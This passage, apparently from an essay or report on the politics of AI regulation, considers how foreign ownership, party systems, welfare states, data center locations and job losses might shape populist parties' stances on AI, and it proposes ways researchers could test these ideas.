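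**Foreign ownership** of AI companies could lead a populist party to support or oppose restrictions on AI. A nationalist outside the US can attack American AI companies as foreign, but can also argue that restrictions at home would increase dependence on them. The British government used the second argument against Polanski, saying that a pause would leave the country reliant on overseas computing for sensitive data. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, from Chatham House, notes that dozens of countries worry about depending on today's technology providers. Alliances may matter too. Elon Musk endorsed the AfD before Germany's 2025 election, which gives the party a reason not to antagonize AI leaders. To test the effect of ownership, researchers could randomly describe the same data center to AfD or Reform voters as American-owned or domestic and see whether opposition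 changes.

**Party systems** may explain why the American right argues about AI in public. American candidates win their nominations in primaries, so a senator can defy the party's leader and still be renominated if local voters approve. Most European parties choose their own candidates and expect them to vote together. A European who distrusts AI companies can also vote for a radical-left or Green party, while an American conservative has few alternatives to the Republican Party. This explanation is plausible, but no one has compared enough countries to test it.

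**Welfare states** explain less of the difference between countries, because compensation received little attention in almost every parliament even though benefits varied widely. Generous benefits could still make job losses less frightening and reduce demand for restrictions, though they didn't prevent the link between robots and radical-right voting in western Europe.

**The location of data centers** could matter most to parties that hold rural seats, because land is cheap in rural areas and a large building stands out. It may already have caused some of the right-wing opposition to AI in the US. Researchers could test this by checking whether members of parliament become more critical of AI after a company applies to build a data center in their district, compared with members of the same party elsewhere.

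Party positions could also change if AI visibly eliminates many jobs. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, warned in September 2026 that such losses could trigger a "populist backlash" (IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026)). Chueri and Törnberg think the radical right might then turn fear of AI into a nationalist cause. A party that has praised AI in parliament could still blame the job losses on foreign companies or the government that invited them.
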